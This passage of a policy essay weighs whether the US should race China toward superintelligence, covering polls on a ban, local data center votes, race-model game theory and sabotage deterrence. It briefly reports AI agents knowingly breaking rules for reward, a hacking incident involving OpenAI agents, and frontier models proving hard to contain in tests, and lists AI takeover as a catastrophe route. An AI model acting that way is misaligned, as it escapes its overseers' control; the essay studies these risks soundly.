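The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would pass the third test more completely than any existing law, because it would stop a system before anyone built it. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed the act in September, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders). It would permanently ban developing or deploying superintelligence, pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator had set safety rules, and direct the government to seek international agreements. Axios' *Bernie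 Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls Sanders the first prominent American politician to demand an outright ban.

The bill has not become law. Casar said in November that the next Congress should prioritize a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). In early December, Sanders called AI a national emergency and asked for the full ban again, according to Newsweek's *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (2026).

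Many voters would support the ban. In late September the public affairs firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 1,000 registered voters about superintelligent AI, which it defined as AI "smarter than humans at nearly everything", including science, strategy and persuasion. Mousicos (2026) reports in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* that 58 percent opposed companies building it and 61 percent thought humans would keep little or no control over it. Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, asked more than 1,300 likely voters about the senator's proposal. According to Common Dreams, 68 percent supported it, including majorities in both parties, and 25 percent opposed it.

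Support for a ban depends heavily on the alternative. In June, the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for regulation, asked 1,007 likely voters to choose between pairs of policies. Its report, *The AI Safety Majority*, says that they preferred mandatory safety standards to an outright ban on more powerful systems by 66 percent to 21. They preferred a temporary ban to no regulation by 63 percent to 17. These results are consistent with the Data for Progress poll, since a person can support a ban when asked about it alone and still like standards better. But the results don't show that voters would prefer the senator's bill to a milder one. The sample came from online panels that people volunteer to join, and the institute puts the margin of error at 4.2 points.

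Pollsters with less stake in the result find a similar preference for caution. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 86 percent of adults supported independent safety standards even if the standards slowed development. Asked about the pace, 30 percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety, and 47 percent wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* likewise found that Americans wanted to slow AI rather than stop it.

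*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports on an October poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organization. About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and slightly under half said the same about competing with China. In an earlier Fox News poll of 1,001 registered voters, in December 2025, about eight in ten chose developing AI carefully over moving fast to stay ahead of countries like China. Voters may be underestimating the danger of a Chinese lead, which a poll can't settle, but the results do show that a government racing as fast as it can is not following most of its citizens' stated wishes.

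The fourth test is whether those citizens can do anything about it. Voting out a government changes AI policy only if its replacement has a different policy, and so far national elections have given voters little choice. About six weeks before the November elections, Wilkins (2026) argued in *Democrat and Republican Politicians Are Both Terrified to Go Against the AI* that neither party was willing to act on voters' mistrust of AI companies. Ortutay and Sanders found that 67 percent of adults disapproved of how Trump was handling AI, but that few thought either party had an advantage on the subject. Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026) reports that likely Democratic presidential candidates avoided the question of a pause.

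### Forty-one votes on data centers

On November 3, 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures to restrict data center construction, according to a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026) reports that the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, and lists utility bills, water use and air pollution among opponents' reasons. Some candidates have gone further, including Mike Rogers, the Republican nominee for the Senate in Michigan, who backed a one-year moratorium on new data centers.

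These decisions have given citizens more direct power than any others so far, but over the part of AI that least affects how a model behaves.

| Decision | Can it see? | Can it bind? | Can it stop or reverse? | Can voters change it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | No, reports go to company boards | No | No | Only by electing people who will pass a law |
| California's SB 53 | Partly | Yes, with small fines | No | Yes, in California |
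| EU AI Act | Yes, for models on the European market | Yes, with large fines | Within Europe | Yes, slowly |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Would need a strong regulator | Only if it passes | Only if it passes | Yes, through Congress |
| Local data center measures | Buildings, not models | Buildings, not models | Mostly before construction | Yes, directly |

A town can learn how much water a data center will use, but it can't find out which models will run there, and blocking construction doesn't stop the developer from training the same model in another state. The European Commission can examine a model, but European voters have never voted on whether to release one.

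The evidence is mixed on whether the November votes were a verdict on superintelligence. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* found that the share of Americans against new data centers in their area rose from 49 percent in the spring to 61 percent, while their expectations of AI and their views on regulating it barely changed. This suggests that people turned against data centers for local reasons. The AI Policy Institute's poll suggests instead that opposition depends partly on how AI is regulated. In one pairing, 57 percent would ban a local data center rather than let a company build it under no AI-specific rules, but the same ban lost when the alternative included required safeguards. Because respondents were prompted to connect the two subjects, the poll is weaker evidence about what voters had in mind in November. But if the connection is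 real, regulating AI might get more data centers built than promising to beat China would.

### When a democracy chooses to build slowly

Supporters of the race to deploy frontier compute want democratic institutions to shape AI, and they also want democracies to build quickly. The November votes show that these goals conflict, since voters in nearly forty towns have used those institutions to slow construction.

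Some people will see this as democracy doing its job. Residents live with the noise and higher bills, so they can judge them from experience, which is all Popper asked of voters. They also vote before anyone depends on the building, when it is still easy to refuse. An official who overrode the vote to protect democracy from China would make the country somewhat less democratic.

The opposite reading is that scattered local vetoes help autocracies take the lead in AI. A town that refuses a data center gets all the benefit of less noise but shares any harm to national security with the whole country. Every town could want the United States to lead in AI and still prefer that the data centers were built elsewhere. If so, forty local votes might add up to a national policy that most of the same people would reject. China's leaders don't need local approval to build, and neither do the rulers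 of the Gulf states, where some of the unwanted data centers might go.

How much computing capacity the country would lose depends on whether the projects move or are cancelled. If each of forty towns permanently blocked a 250-megawatt site, Fluidstack's standard size, the country would lose 10 gigawatts, as much as Fluidstack's old target for 2027. The actual loss is probably much smaller, because many developers will find another county and chips meant for a blocked site can be installed elsewhere.

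Suppose local opposition spreads until American compute grows only twofold a year instead of 2.5-fold, while China's keeps growing 2.5-fold. The United States has received about 7.2 times as much AI compute as China since 2022. After two years of slower growth, the ratio would fall to about 4.6 (7.2 × 0.8²), and China would need almost nine years to draw level. The vetoes would do little damage by that measure, but American compute would be about six months behind where it would otherwise have been, and American models lead by only about three to seven months. China's record shows that compute and model quality don't move in lockstep, so a six-month loss of compute would not necessarily shorten the model lead by six months. Still, supporters of the race have reason to worry if the opposition keeps growing.

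Congress could settle the conflict by deciding where data centers may go and compensating the towns that take them. It could also set a national pace for construction, which would let voters judge the benefits and risks together. Local measures can't do that because they decide only whether to build in a particular place.

### Who should set the pace

In June 2026, OpenAI published *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, which argues that democratic governments must set the rules and that no single company should decide how fast AI advances. OpenAI wants Congress to turn the common parts of SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois into national requirements, with yearly outside audits. It also proposes that the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluate the most capable models before release.

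OpenAI's plan would pass the first test and much of the second but deliberately fails the third. The center would recommend changes, "not approve or block deployments". If the center missed its deadline, the company could release the model without penalty. OpenAI argues that a new agency needs time to build expertise, and that a single gatekeeper would be a mistake. Those are fair concerns about an agency with a small staff. But the government could only comment on the pace of deployment, not set it, because it couldn't refuse a release. It could act only by passing another law, perhaps after the model was already in use.

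The plan would also replace state laws on the same risks. One national standard is simpler for companies, but if a later administration stopped enforcing it, California could no longer regulate those risks itself. OpenAI also wants the United States to protect its advantage in compute, and calls this a safety strategy. OpenAI doesn't explain what should happen if voters decide to give up part of that advantage to go slower.

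In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026), a scholar of political communication, objects to companies, even well-meaning ones, setting their own pace. He is responding to Amodei's essay on pacing, which proposes, among other things, that outside evaluators work inside each developer's offices, much as regulators place supervisors in banks. Karpf replies that banks let supervisors in because the government requires it. Without that requirement, he expects evaluators to become dependent on the companies they watch, because someone who works beside Anthropic's engineers for a fifth of their pay will eventually apply for a job like theirs. The same objection applies to the outside auditors in the White House accord.

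Karpf compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's auditing of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts. The example is stronger than he suggests, because American law already required Enron to have an independent auditor. The audits failed anyway, partly because Enron paid Andersen more for consulting than for auditing. Congress then created a public board to inspect auditors and restricted the other services they could sell to the companies they audited. So a legal requirement alone would not fix the problem Karpf describes. The law would also have to specify who pays the evaluators, who checks their work and who can act on what they find.

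Karpf thinks Amodei's worry is sincere but secondary to Anthropic's commercial ambitions, since the company is preparing to go public. His objection doesn't show that companies should wait for a law before letting evaluators in, because even an evaluator with weak powers can notice something that nobody outside the company would otherwise learn.

### Consent and its limits

Some critics say regulation comes too late because the companies never asked whether people wanted superintelligence. Torres (2026), in *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, calls this a form of tyranny. Torres imagines the head of a fertilizer company announcing a new compound that might explode and kill everyone in North America. The authorities would rush to arrest him, yet AI executives give similar odds about their own product and keep building it. Torres objects most to the promise that democracy will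 begin after superintelligence arrives, when the most important decision will already have been made.

A defender can reply that nobody voted on electricity or the internet either. Democracies usually let people build things and regulate them once the harm is clear, and Americans elected the government that permits this race. That argument works for most technologies, but it is weak for one that might leave people unable to change their minds, because a later vote would come too late to withdraw consent. If the executives believe their own estimates of the danger, their case is closer to the fertilizer company's than to Edison's.

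Torres considers it obvious that people don't want the future the companies are building. The polls partly support this. Most voters in Bryson Gillette's survey opposed building superintelligence, and a Blue Rose Research survey of about 2,000 Americans, discussed in Teslo's *Building an unpopular world* (2026), found that they don't consider Silicon Valley's visions of an AI utopia desirable. Teslo also recounts an interview with an Anthropic researcher who expects AI to make nearly everyone permanently unemployable. The researcher said that people should be angry with him, and that he lives in a bubble and won't meet them.

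Getting consent would be much harder than Torres suggests. Torres wants people of every nation and culture to take part in the design from the start. *When did the rest of us consent to AI?*, a column in South Africa's Daily Maverick, calls for a referendum on technologies that affect all of humanity. No existing body could hold such a vote, and many governments would not let their citizens vote freely. Congress could at least ask Americans, but most of the people superintelligence would affect live elsewhere.

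Libertarians doubt that a vote would make the result free. McGarry (2026), in *Democracy in Artificial Intelligence*, criticizes an earlier OpenAI paper that proposed steering AI through a democratic process. He argues that when 50.1 percent of people agree on something, the other 49.9 percent still have to obey, and that officials who say "we" usually mean themselves. He gives the example of the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic, arguing that a few officials decided to punish the company for their own reasons, without the American people having made that decision. Following the French writer Alexis de Tocqueville, McGarry wants most decisions to stay with families, businesses and churches, which can each choose differently and together keep the state from becoming too strong.

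This is a useful warning to anyone who treats "democratic" and "free" as synonyms, as Fluidstack nearly does in its slogan. Courts and constitutional rights exist partly to protect people from majorities. But McGarry accepts that some questions can have only one answer for everybody, and whether to build superintelligence seems to be one of them. A family can decide not to use a chatbot, but it can't opt out of a system that takes over the country's power grid. And a business whose superintelligence could defeat the army, as in Dickens's story, wouldn't be much of a counterweight in Tocqueville's sense.

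## What racing does to safety and the risk of war

Most Americans tell pollsters that they want companies to develop AI carefully. The usual reply is that America would then lose to a careless China. That reply justifies hurrying only if step 5 is right that racing does more good than harm. Courts and elections could not repair two of the possible harms. Developers in a hurry may skip the work needed to keep superintelligence under control, and a country falling behind may start a war to stop its rival.

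### A model of the race

Much of the debate goes back to *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a short mathematical paper that models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

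Every team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team with e = 0 doesn't mind who wins, and a team with e = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by d. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can win only by cutting its own safety to just below s − d. It has two options:

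- It can let the leader win. The leader's AI works with probability s, so this is worth s(1 − e) to the second team.
- It can undercut the leader. Its own AI then works with a probability of almost s − d, so this is worth almost s − d.

The second team holds back as long as s(1 − e) is at least s − d, which simplifies to s ≤ d/e. The leader also loses everything in a disaster, so it wants as much safety as it can get, but its rival will overtake it if s is above d/e. It therefore chooses s = d/e, or complete safety if d is larger than e. When it chooses d/e, the risk of disaster is 1 − d/e, which agrees with the formula in the paper.

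| Lead (d) | Enmity (e) | Leader's safety | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 20% |
| 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0% |

Both sides of the debate can cite this result. Doubling the lead from 0.2 to 0.4 cuts the risk from 60 percent to 20, which is what Aschenbrenner and Anthropic would hope for. Doubling the enmity as well puts the risk back at 60 percent. A policy that increased both the lead and the enmity by half would leave the risk unchanged. Export controls could work like that, since they slow Chinese labs but also give Beijing a reason to fear what the United States plans to do with its lead. Nobody has measured the enmity, e, so we can't tell from the model which effect is larger.

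The number of teams also affects the risk. If capabilities fall at random between 0 and 1 and enmity is 0.5, the paper's formula gives a 42 percent risk with two teams and 67 percent with five, because the best two of five are likely to be close in capability. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI already make five without counting anyone in China. An American developer's nearest rival may well be another American developer, and a longer lead over China would not change that. American companies presumably fear one another's success less than they fear China's, which reduces the risk.

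Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that information makes the race more dangerous. With two teams and enmity of 0.5, both choose complete safety if neither knows its own capability or its rival's, because they can't tell whether a small cut in safety would change the result. When both teams know both capabilities, the average risk is 42 percent. Today's developers can see roughly where they stand from public test scores.

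The model leaves out a great deal:

- It assumes that precautions always cost speed. Some safety work makes a model more useful, and a company would do it anyway.
- It assumes that complete safety is possible. If nobody knows how to control superintelligence, a comfortable lead only gives a team more time to look for a method.
- The teams know how much risk they are running. A leader who underestimates it will take too few precautions however far ahead it is.
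- They can't steal from each other, attack each other or make agreements.
- No team thinks a rival's victory is worse than a disaster, although Cold War politicians who said "better dead than Red" seemed to think so.

The lead is also measured in the model's own units, so we can't use it to judge whether the 12-to-24-month lead that Anthropic wants over Chinese labs would be enough.

### Pressure inside the companies

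AI companies have sometimes behaved like the teams in the model. In January 2023, a few weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, *The New York Times* reported that Google planned to "recalibrate" how much risk it would accept when releasing AI products. In April 2025 OpenAI changed its safety rules to let it relax some requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any relaxation and to keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. Even so, the new rule makes OpenAI's level of safety depend on what its competitors do.

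Companies also have to divide their compute between safety work and everything else. OpenAI promised in 2023 to give a fifth of the compute it had secured to a team working on how to control superintelligence. It disbanded the team the next year, and *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) cites a report that it never kept the promise. Competition is a likely reason, but another possible one is that the company's leaders had fallen out over how to run it.

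There is more recent evidence that the leading developers have trouble controlling their models. Rendall and colleagues argue that AI systems knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward, citing the summer 2026 hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents and the AI company Hugging Face. On November 24, Axios reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models, which had proved hard to contain or control in tests. Some insiders thought the companies could fix the problem, while others wanted training to stop.

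The Axios report is good evidence that the danger worries people who work closely with the models. It is weaker evidence about how racing affects safety. The companies had not released these models, and both said that safety might slow them down, which suggests they were not cutting every precaution to win. A better test would compare how long the same company tests its models when a rival is close behind and when it isn't.

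### The case against racing

The philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that a country is racing if its main aim in AI is to reach human-level AI before anyone else. They think the case for racing rests on four beliefs: that such AI is feasible soon, that controlling it gives a decisive advantage, that it matters a great deal who gets that advantage, and that somebody else is racing or soon will be. They first grant all four beliefs and argue that racing is still a mistake.

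They list five ways in which AI could kill a hundred million people or do comparable harm:

1. AI with the wrong goals takes over.
2. Someone uses obedient AI to seize power.
3. A country that expects to lose the race starts a war.
4. A series of smaller disruptions brings society down.
5. People hand over power gradually until they can't take it back.

Technical work on alignment could solve only the first problem. Aschenbrenner wants to use part of an American lead for this work, but a six-month pause in the laboratories wouldn't produce a treaty with China or new laws on who may use superintelligence. Treaties and laws also take time, and they usually require public discussion, which is difficult when each side keeps secrets from the other.

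Racing also leaves less time for technical safety work. If a country doubles its pace, researchers have half as long to learn how to control each generation of models before the next one replaces it. Many safety methods also help only if someone can stop. For example, a test that shows a model is dangerous has little value if the developer is under too much pressure to delay the release.

Supporters of racing reply that slowing AI down would also slow safety research, because researchers need advanced models to study and such models will soon do much of the research themselves. This is a good reason to give safety researchers the best models and plenty of compute, but not to replace those models quickly. At a slower pace, researchers would get the same models and have longer to work with them.

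*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the assumptions behind the case for racing also show why racing is dangerous. The case for racing assumes that superintelligence could defeat a superpower's army, so losing control of it would be about as bad as losing a war to a superpower. It also assumes that AI will improve extremely fast, since otherwise rivals would catch up before the leader gained a decisive advantage. But people are most likely to lose control of AI when it is improving fast, because a control method that works on one generation may fail on a much stronger one a few months later.

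This objection is strongest against people who expect a decisive advantage, as Aschenbrenner does, and weaker against Anthropic, which expects a continuing contest. Someone who thinks a lead will bring only better computer security and more exports has less reason to fear an AI takeover, but also much less reason to race.

### When holding back makes sense

Many supporters of racing accept that everyone would be safer if nobody raced, but think each side will race anyway. In game theory this is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side is better off racing no matter what the other does, but both would be better off if neither raced.

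Katzke and Futerman think the situation is a trust dilemma instead, in which each side would rather hold back as long as it expects the other to do the same. In their example, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If p is the chance that a state's rival will hold back, then holding back is worth 10p to that state and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), so it should hold back if p is greater than one in nine.

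The result depends almost entirely on the value of 2 assigned to winning alone. If winning alone were worth 9, a state would need to see at least an even chance that its rival would hold back before it held back itself. If it were worth more than 10, the game would again be a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman chose a low number because they think the winner would first have to avoid a war, then keep control of its AI, and then stop the people in charge of the AI from taking over the country. Anyone who thinks those dangers are small would choose a higher number.

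Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are less pessimistic about winning. They give each side a payoff of 3 if neither races and 1 if both do. If only one side races, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, but on these numbers it is never worse than holding back, whatever the rival does, and it is better if there is any chance that the rival will race. Their case therefore also depends on their claim that a country that holds back makes its rival less likely to race. On their numbers, holding back is the better choice if it reduces the rival's chance of racing by more than a third, for instance from 90 percent to below 60. They take no position on what to do about a rival that is certain to race whatever the other country does.

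*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) makes an important improvement to the 2013 model by letting a catastrophe be much worse than losing. It assumes that racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, a rough estimate based on surveys of AI researchers. In one of those surveys, of more than 2,700 people, between 38 and 51 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance of such a catastrophe.

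Suppose, in a simplified version, that two states are equally capable and that each values a safe victory at 1, defeat at 0 and a catastrophe at −C. If both hold back, each has an even chance of winning safely, which is worth 0.5. If one races alone, it is certain to win but runs the 15 percent risk of catastrophe, so racing is worth 0.85 − 0.15C. Holding back is better if C is above 2.3, which means a catastrophe is more than 2.3 times as bad as a safe victory is good. Any government that takes human extinction seriously should set C far higher.

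But if the other state is racing, the 15 percent risk exists whoever wins, so it cancels out of the comparison and racing is better however large C is. Two governments terrified of superintelligence could therefore race toward it, each because the other was doing so. The full model has a similar result when the two sides are close. When one is clearly ahead, the leader may prefer to pause, while the follower sees the pause as its best chance to catch up. Aschenbrenner's planned six-month stop would therefore work only if the lead was too long for China to close in that time, even with an all-out effort.

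These four papers agree partly because they share authors. Dung helped write three of them, and two of Roussel's co-authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. Unlike Fluidstack and Anthropic, the researchers have no large investments at stake, but their papers are not four independent opinions.

### Why a wide lead could provoke a war

Anthropic would answer that a close race is the dangerous kind, because it leaves companies little time to test their models. The race model supports this, provided American companies don't use up a longer lead over China by racing one another.

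A wide lead has a different danger, which the model leaves out because its teams can't fight. If China's leaders believed the United States would soon be able to disarm them, they might attack while they still could. In the dilemma Katzke and Futerman describe, the lead won't last if Chinese spies can steal American models, but if they can't, China may have no way to stop the American project except by force.

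Katzke and Futerman can think of only three ways for the United States to avoid this danger, and none of them helps the case for racing:

- China might not realize what superintelligence could do, but then there would be nobody to race against.
- The United States might keep its progress secret, but it would have to hide enormous data centers, their power supplies and the people working on them.
- China might believe that it could still win, but that requires a close race, with no spare time for safety.

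A wider lead gives a developer more time for safety, but it is also more likely to frighten a rival into attacking. In the race model, widening the lead from 0.2 to 0.4 raises the chance of a good outcome from 40 percent to 80. If a close race carried no risk of war, and a war were as bad as any other disaster, the wider lead would still be better unless it brought at least a 50 percent chance of war. Widening the lead again, from 0.4 to 0.5, removes only the last 20 percentage points of risk, so a 20 percent chance of war would cancel the benefit. A moderate lead might therefore be safer than an overwhelming one.

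Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that a country would attack. Politicians are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it is very close. A cyberattack might not do enough damage, and bombing data centers in a country with nuclear weapons could start a nuclear war. History mostly supports their doubts. The United States had a nuclear monopoly and still let the Soviet Union build a bomb. In 1963 and 1964 American officials considered attacking China's nuclear program and even sounded out Moscow about it, but no one tried to stop China before it tested its first bomb in October 1964. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, but neither could strike back with nuclear weapons.

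But none of those programs threatened to make another country's nuclear weapons useless. The closest precedent is probably the missile shield that President Reagan announced in 1983. It alarmed Soviet leaders, who responded with diplomacy and plans for countermeasures rather than an attack. They also had years to see that the shield wouldn't work, whereas a sudden take-off might give China only months. Rendall and colleagues point out that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis over a much smaller change in the balance of power. Katzke and Futerman also cite a war game about a race to advanced AI, in which the countries that were behind regularly ended up fighting. A game shows what its players find plausible, not necessarily what governments would do.

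War could also start by accident. Governments can't assess a rival's secret AI models as easily as they can count its missiles, so each side might overestimate its own strength in a crisis. A country that feared losing its nuclear weapons might let computers decide when to launch them. The Soviet Union built a partly automated system, known as the "dead hand", to ensure it could retaliate even if an attack killed its leaders. Taiwan adds to the danger because it produces most of the world's advanced chips and China claims it as its territory. AI could make a conflict over the island more urgent, even if the conflict began for older reasons.

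### Deterrence by sabotage

In March 2025, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed a way to turn this danger into a restraint. They expect that a great power would sabotage a rival's attempt to gain a decisive advantage through AI if it could. If every country knows this, none has much reason to try. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

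Under the proposal, countries would agree on, or at least announce, a ladder of responses. A country might begin by spying on a rival's project, then secretly sabotage its training runs, then openly attack its computers, and bomb its data centers only as a last resort. Countries would also build data centers far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people, and let one another see some of what happens inside. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) say in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that the clearest trigger would be a large fleet of AI systems designing their own successors without human help.

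Unlike nuclear deterrence, which threatens retaliation after an attack, MAIM relies on a state striking a rival's project before it succeeds, so the attacker needs to know when success is near. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that a similar arrangement may arise by default, but will remain stable only if each side can see enough of the other's work and can disrupt it.

Satellite images can reveal a data center, but not whether its chips are being used to answer customers' questions or to design the next model. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that the deterrence proposal understates this difficulty. A government that watches for better training methods rather than more chips could miss a rival's breakthrough or bomb a site that was doing nothing unusual.

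In *Refining MAIM*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, David Abecassis argues that AI systems could go from automating research to superintelligence in days or weeks, too fast for a government to notice and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put this transition at months to years, and that countries could choose an earlier trigger for responding if necessary. They also say that the limits don't have to be exact. American generals have never said precisely which cyberattack would bring a nuclear response, yet nobody has shut down the American power grid.

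Researchers at RAND object that the threat of sabotage may not deter anyone. A country loses its project whether it gives the project up or has it sabotaged, so it might as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that sabotage would still slow such a country down and force it to spend money on defenses. That is reasonable, but it gives up some of the original promise of deterrence. If the threat doesn't stop the project, the other side has to carry out the sabotage, perhaps many times, against a country with nuclear weapons.

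The record of sabotage isn't encouraging either. Around 2010, malware that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel wrecked about a thousand of Iran's uranium centrifuges, and Iran soon replaced them. After Israel bombed the Iraqi reactor in 1981, Saddam Hussein started a larger and more secret weapons program. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum similarly expect sabotage to delay superintelligence rather than prevent it, because better chips and methods will eventually let developers build it without huge data centers. They add that AI may become so good at finding and fixing software flaws that cyberattacks stop working, which would leave bombing as the only threat.

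MAIM also conflicts with building frontier compute as fast as possible. It works best if each country has a few large, exposed sites. Fluidstack's target would mean hundreds of sites, and an attacker might have to disable many of them. Hendrycks and Khoja also advise against protecting AI projects so heavily that a rival sees the protection as hostile. Yet Aschenbrenner's plan requires heavy protection, because theft could otherwise erase the lead.

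Hendrycks and Khoja argue that most of these dangers come from the race itself. Countries will spy on each other's AI projects and prepare to attack them whether or not anyone calls it a strategy, and they would be safer if they had discussed the limits first. Their critics don't really answer this argument. It is a good reason to talk to China about what would provoke an attack, but a less convincing reason to rely on attacks to keep the peace.

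### Whether China is racing to superintelligence

If China isn't racing, much of the case for the United States to race disappears, and the main danger is that the United States will persuade China to start.

China's government wants to lead in AI. A 2017 national plan set the goal of making the country the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030. The "AI+" plan of August 2025 is mostly about using AI in science, industry, public services and government. It aims for adoption rates for smart devices and AI agents above 70 percent by 2027 and above 90 percent by 2030. Neither plan makes superintelligence a target. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top policy body, did call for attention to *tongyong rengong zhineng*. But the phrase can mean either human-level "artificial general intelligence" or "general-purpose AI", so it is weak evidence on whether the Party is seeking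 human-level AI.

Some Chinese companies are more ambitious than these plans. DeepSeek's founder has said his company's goal is artificial general intelligence. In 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced a roadmap to superintelligence, backed by more than $53 billion of investment. The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, cited the roadmap as a reason not to stop. The investment would buy only about 1.2 gigawatts of data centers at Epoch AI's typical price, and it is a tenth of the value of the data center leases that Anthropic has reportedly signed.

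Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher whom Rendall and colleagues quote, concludes that the story of China racing to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues add that some of these actors probably believe it, while others may be deliberately exaggerating the threat. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued in 2025 that neither the United States nor China was yet in a real race, because governments were investing little in the most advanced models, researchers still moved between countries and laboratories, and companies gave away many leading models. Some of this has since changed. Anthropic says that Chinese labs have begun to keep their best models to themselves, and Washington has made it harder for them to rent chips abroad.

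The Chinese government's treatment of American chips is probably better evidence of what it expects from AI than its speeches are. In November Beijing was still turning away most of Nvidia's H200 chips, although Chinese developers badly needed them. A government that expected superintelligence to decide everything within two or three years would have taken every chip it could get. Beijing seems to care more about building its own chip industry, which makes sense for a country preparing for a long competition.

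Anthropic reads China's intentions differently. It points to the tens of billions of dollars Beijing has spent on AI and chips, and to military strategists who want AI to help China's forces catch up with and then overtake America's. This shows that China takes AI very seriously as a source of power, but not that the government is trying to reach superintelligence first. Public evidence can't rule out a secret program, but the shortage of chips would limit its size.

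Talk of a race is much easier to find among officials in Washington. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended developing human-level AI through a program like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. The Trump administration put "Winning the Race" in the title of its AI plan. If Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are right that each side's choice depends on what it expects the other to do, these statements make China more likely to race.

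### The German bomb

The original Manhattan Project also began as a race against a feared rival. Chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and Germany had some of the best physicists in the world. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that fission might lead to extremely powerful bombs, and that Germany seemed interested.

Germany started an atomic bomb program, but in 1942 its army concluded that a bomb would not be ready in time to affect the war, and the program shrank to a small reactor project. The Americans didn't know this and went on to spend about $2 billion on their own program. In November 1944 an American intelligence team found documents in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at Los Alamos, soon left because he saw no more reason for the work. Almost everyone else stayed,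 and although the race had been against Germany, the United States dropped two bombs on Japan in August 1945.

The fear of a German bomb was reasonable given what people knew in 1939. If Hitler had been close to one, holding back could have been disastrous. Supporters of an American AI race can fairly say they face the same problem, since it may be too late to respond by the time China's intentions are certain. But the United States now has far more information about Chinese AI than it had about German physics. It can test many Chinese models, read Chinese research and estimate how many chips China makes.

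Some of the physicists also worried that a nuclear explosion might set fire to the atmosphere and destroy the world. Katzke and Futerman quote Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, as saying that it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to take that chance. In the race model, he would have put e below 1. His colleagues tested the bomb only after calculating that such a fire was not possible. AI developers have no comparable calculation for loss of control.

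The race against Germany also helped start a real race with the Soviet Union. In 1942 a young Soviet physicist, Georgy Flyorov, noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on fission. He guessed that they were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin, urging him to build one too. Stalin approved a small uranium program that autumn, though spies' reports of the same work probably influenced him more than the letter did. China's leaders can read about an American race in official American documents, without having to infer it as Flyorov did.

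## Choosing between racing, pacing, agreement and a ban

The dangers of racing are a decisive reason against it only if another course is safer, and the other courses can fail too. A democracy could slow its own developers, reach an agreement with China, ban superintelligence, or prepare for several outcomes and delay the choice. Each course needs different conditions to work, and a government should know what failure would look like before choosing one.

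Racing works only if extra compute produces a longer lead and developers use part of that lead to work on safety. It would be failing if Chinese models stayed three to seven months behind while American compute kept growing 2.5-fold a year, or if the lead grew but developers still rushed testing their models.

### Amodei's plan for slowing down

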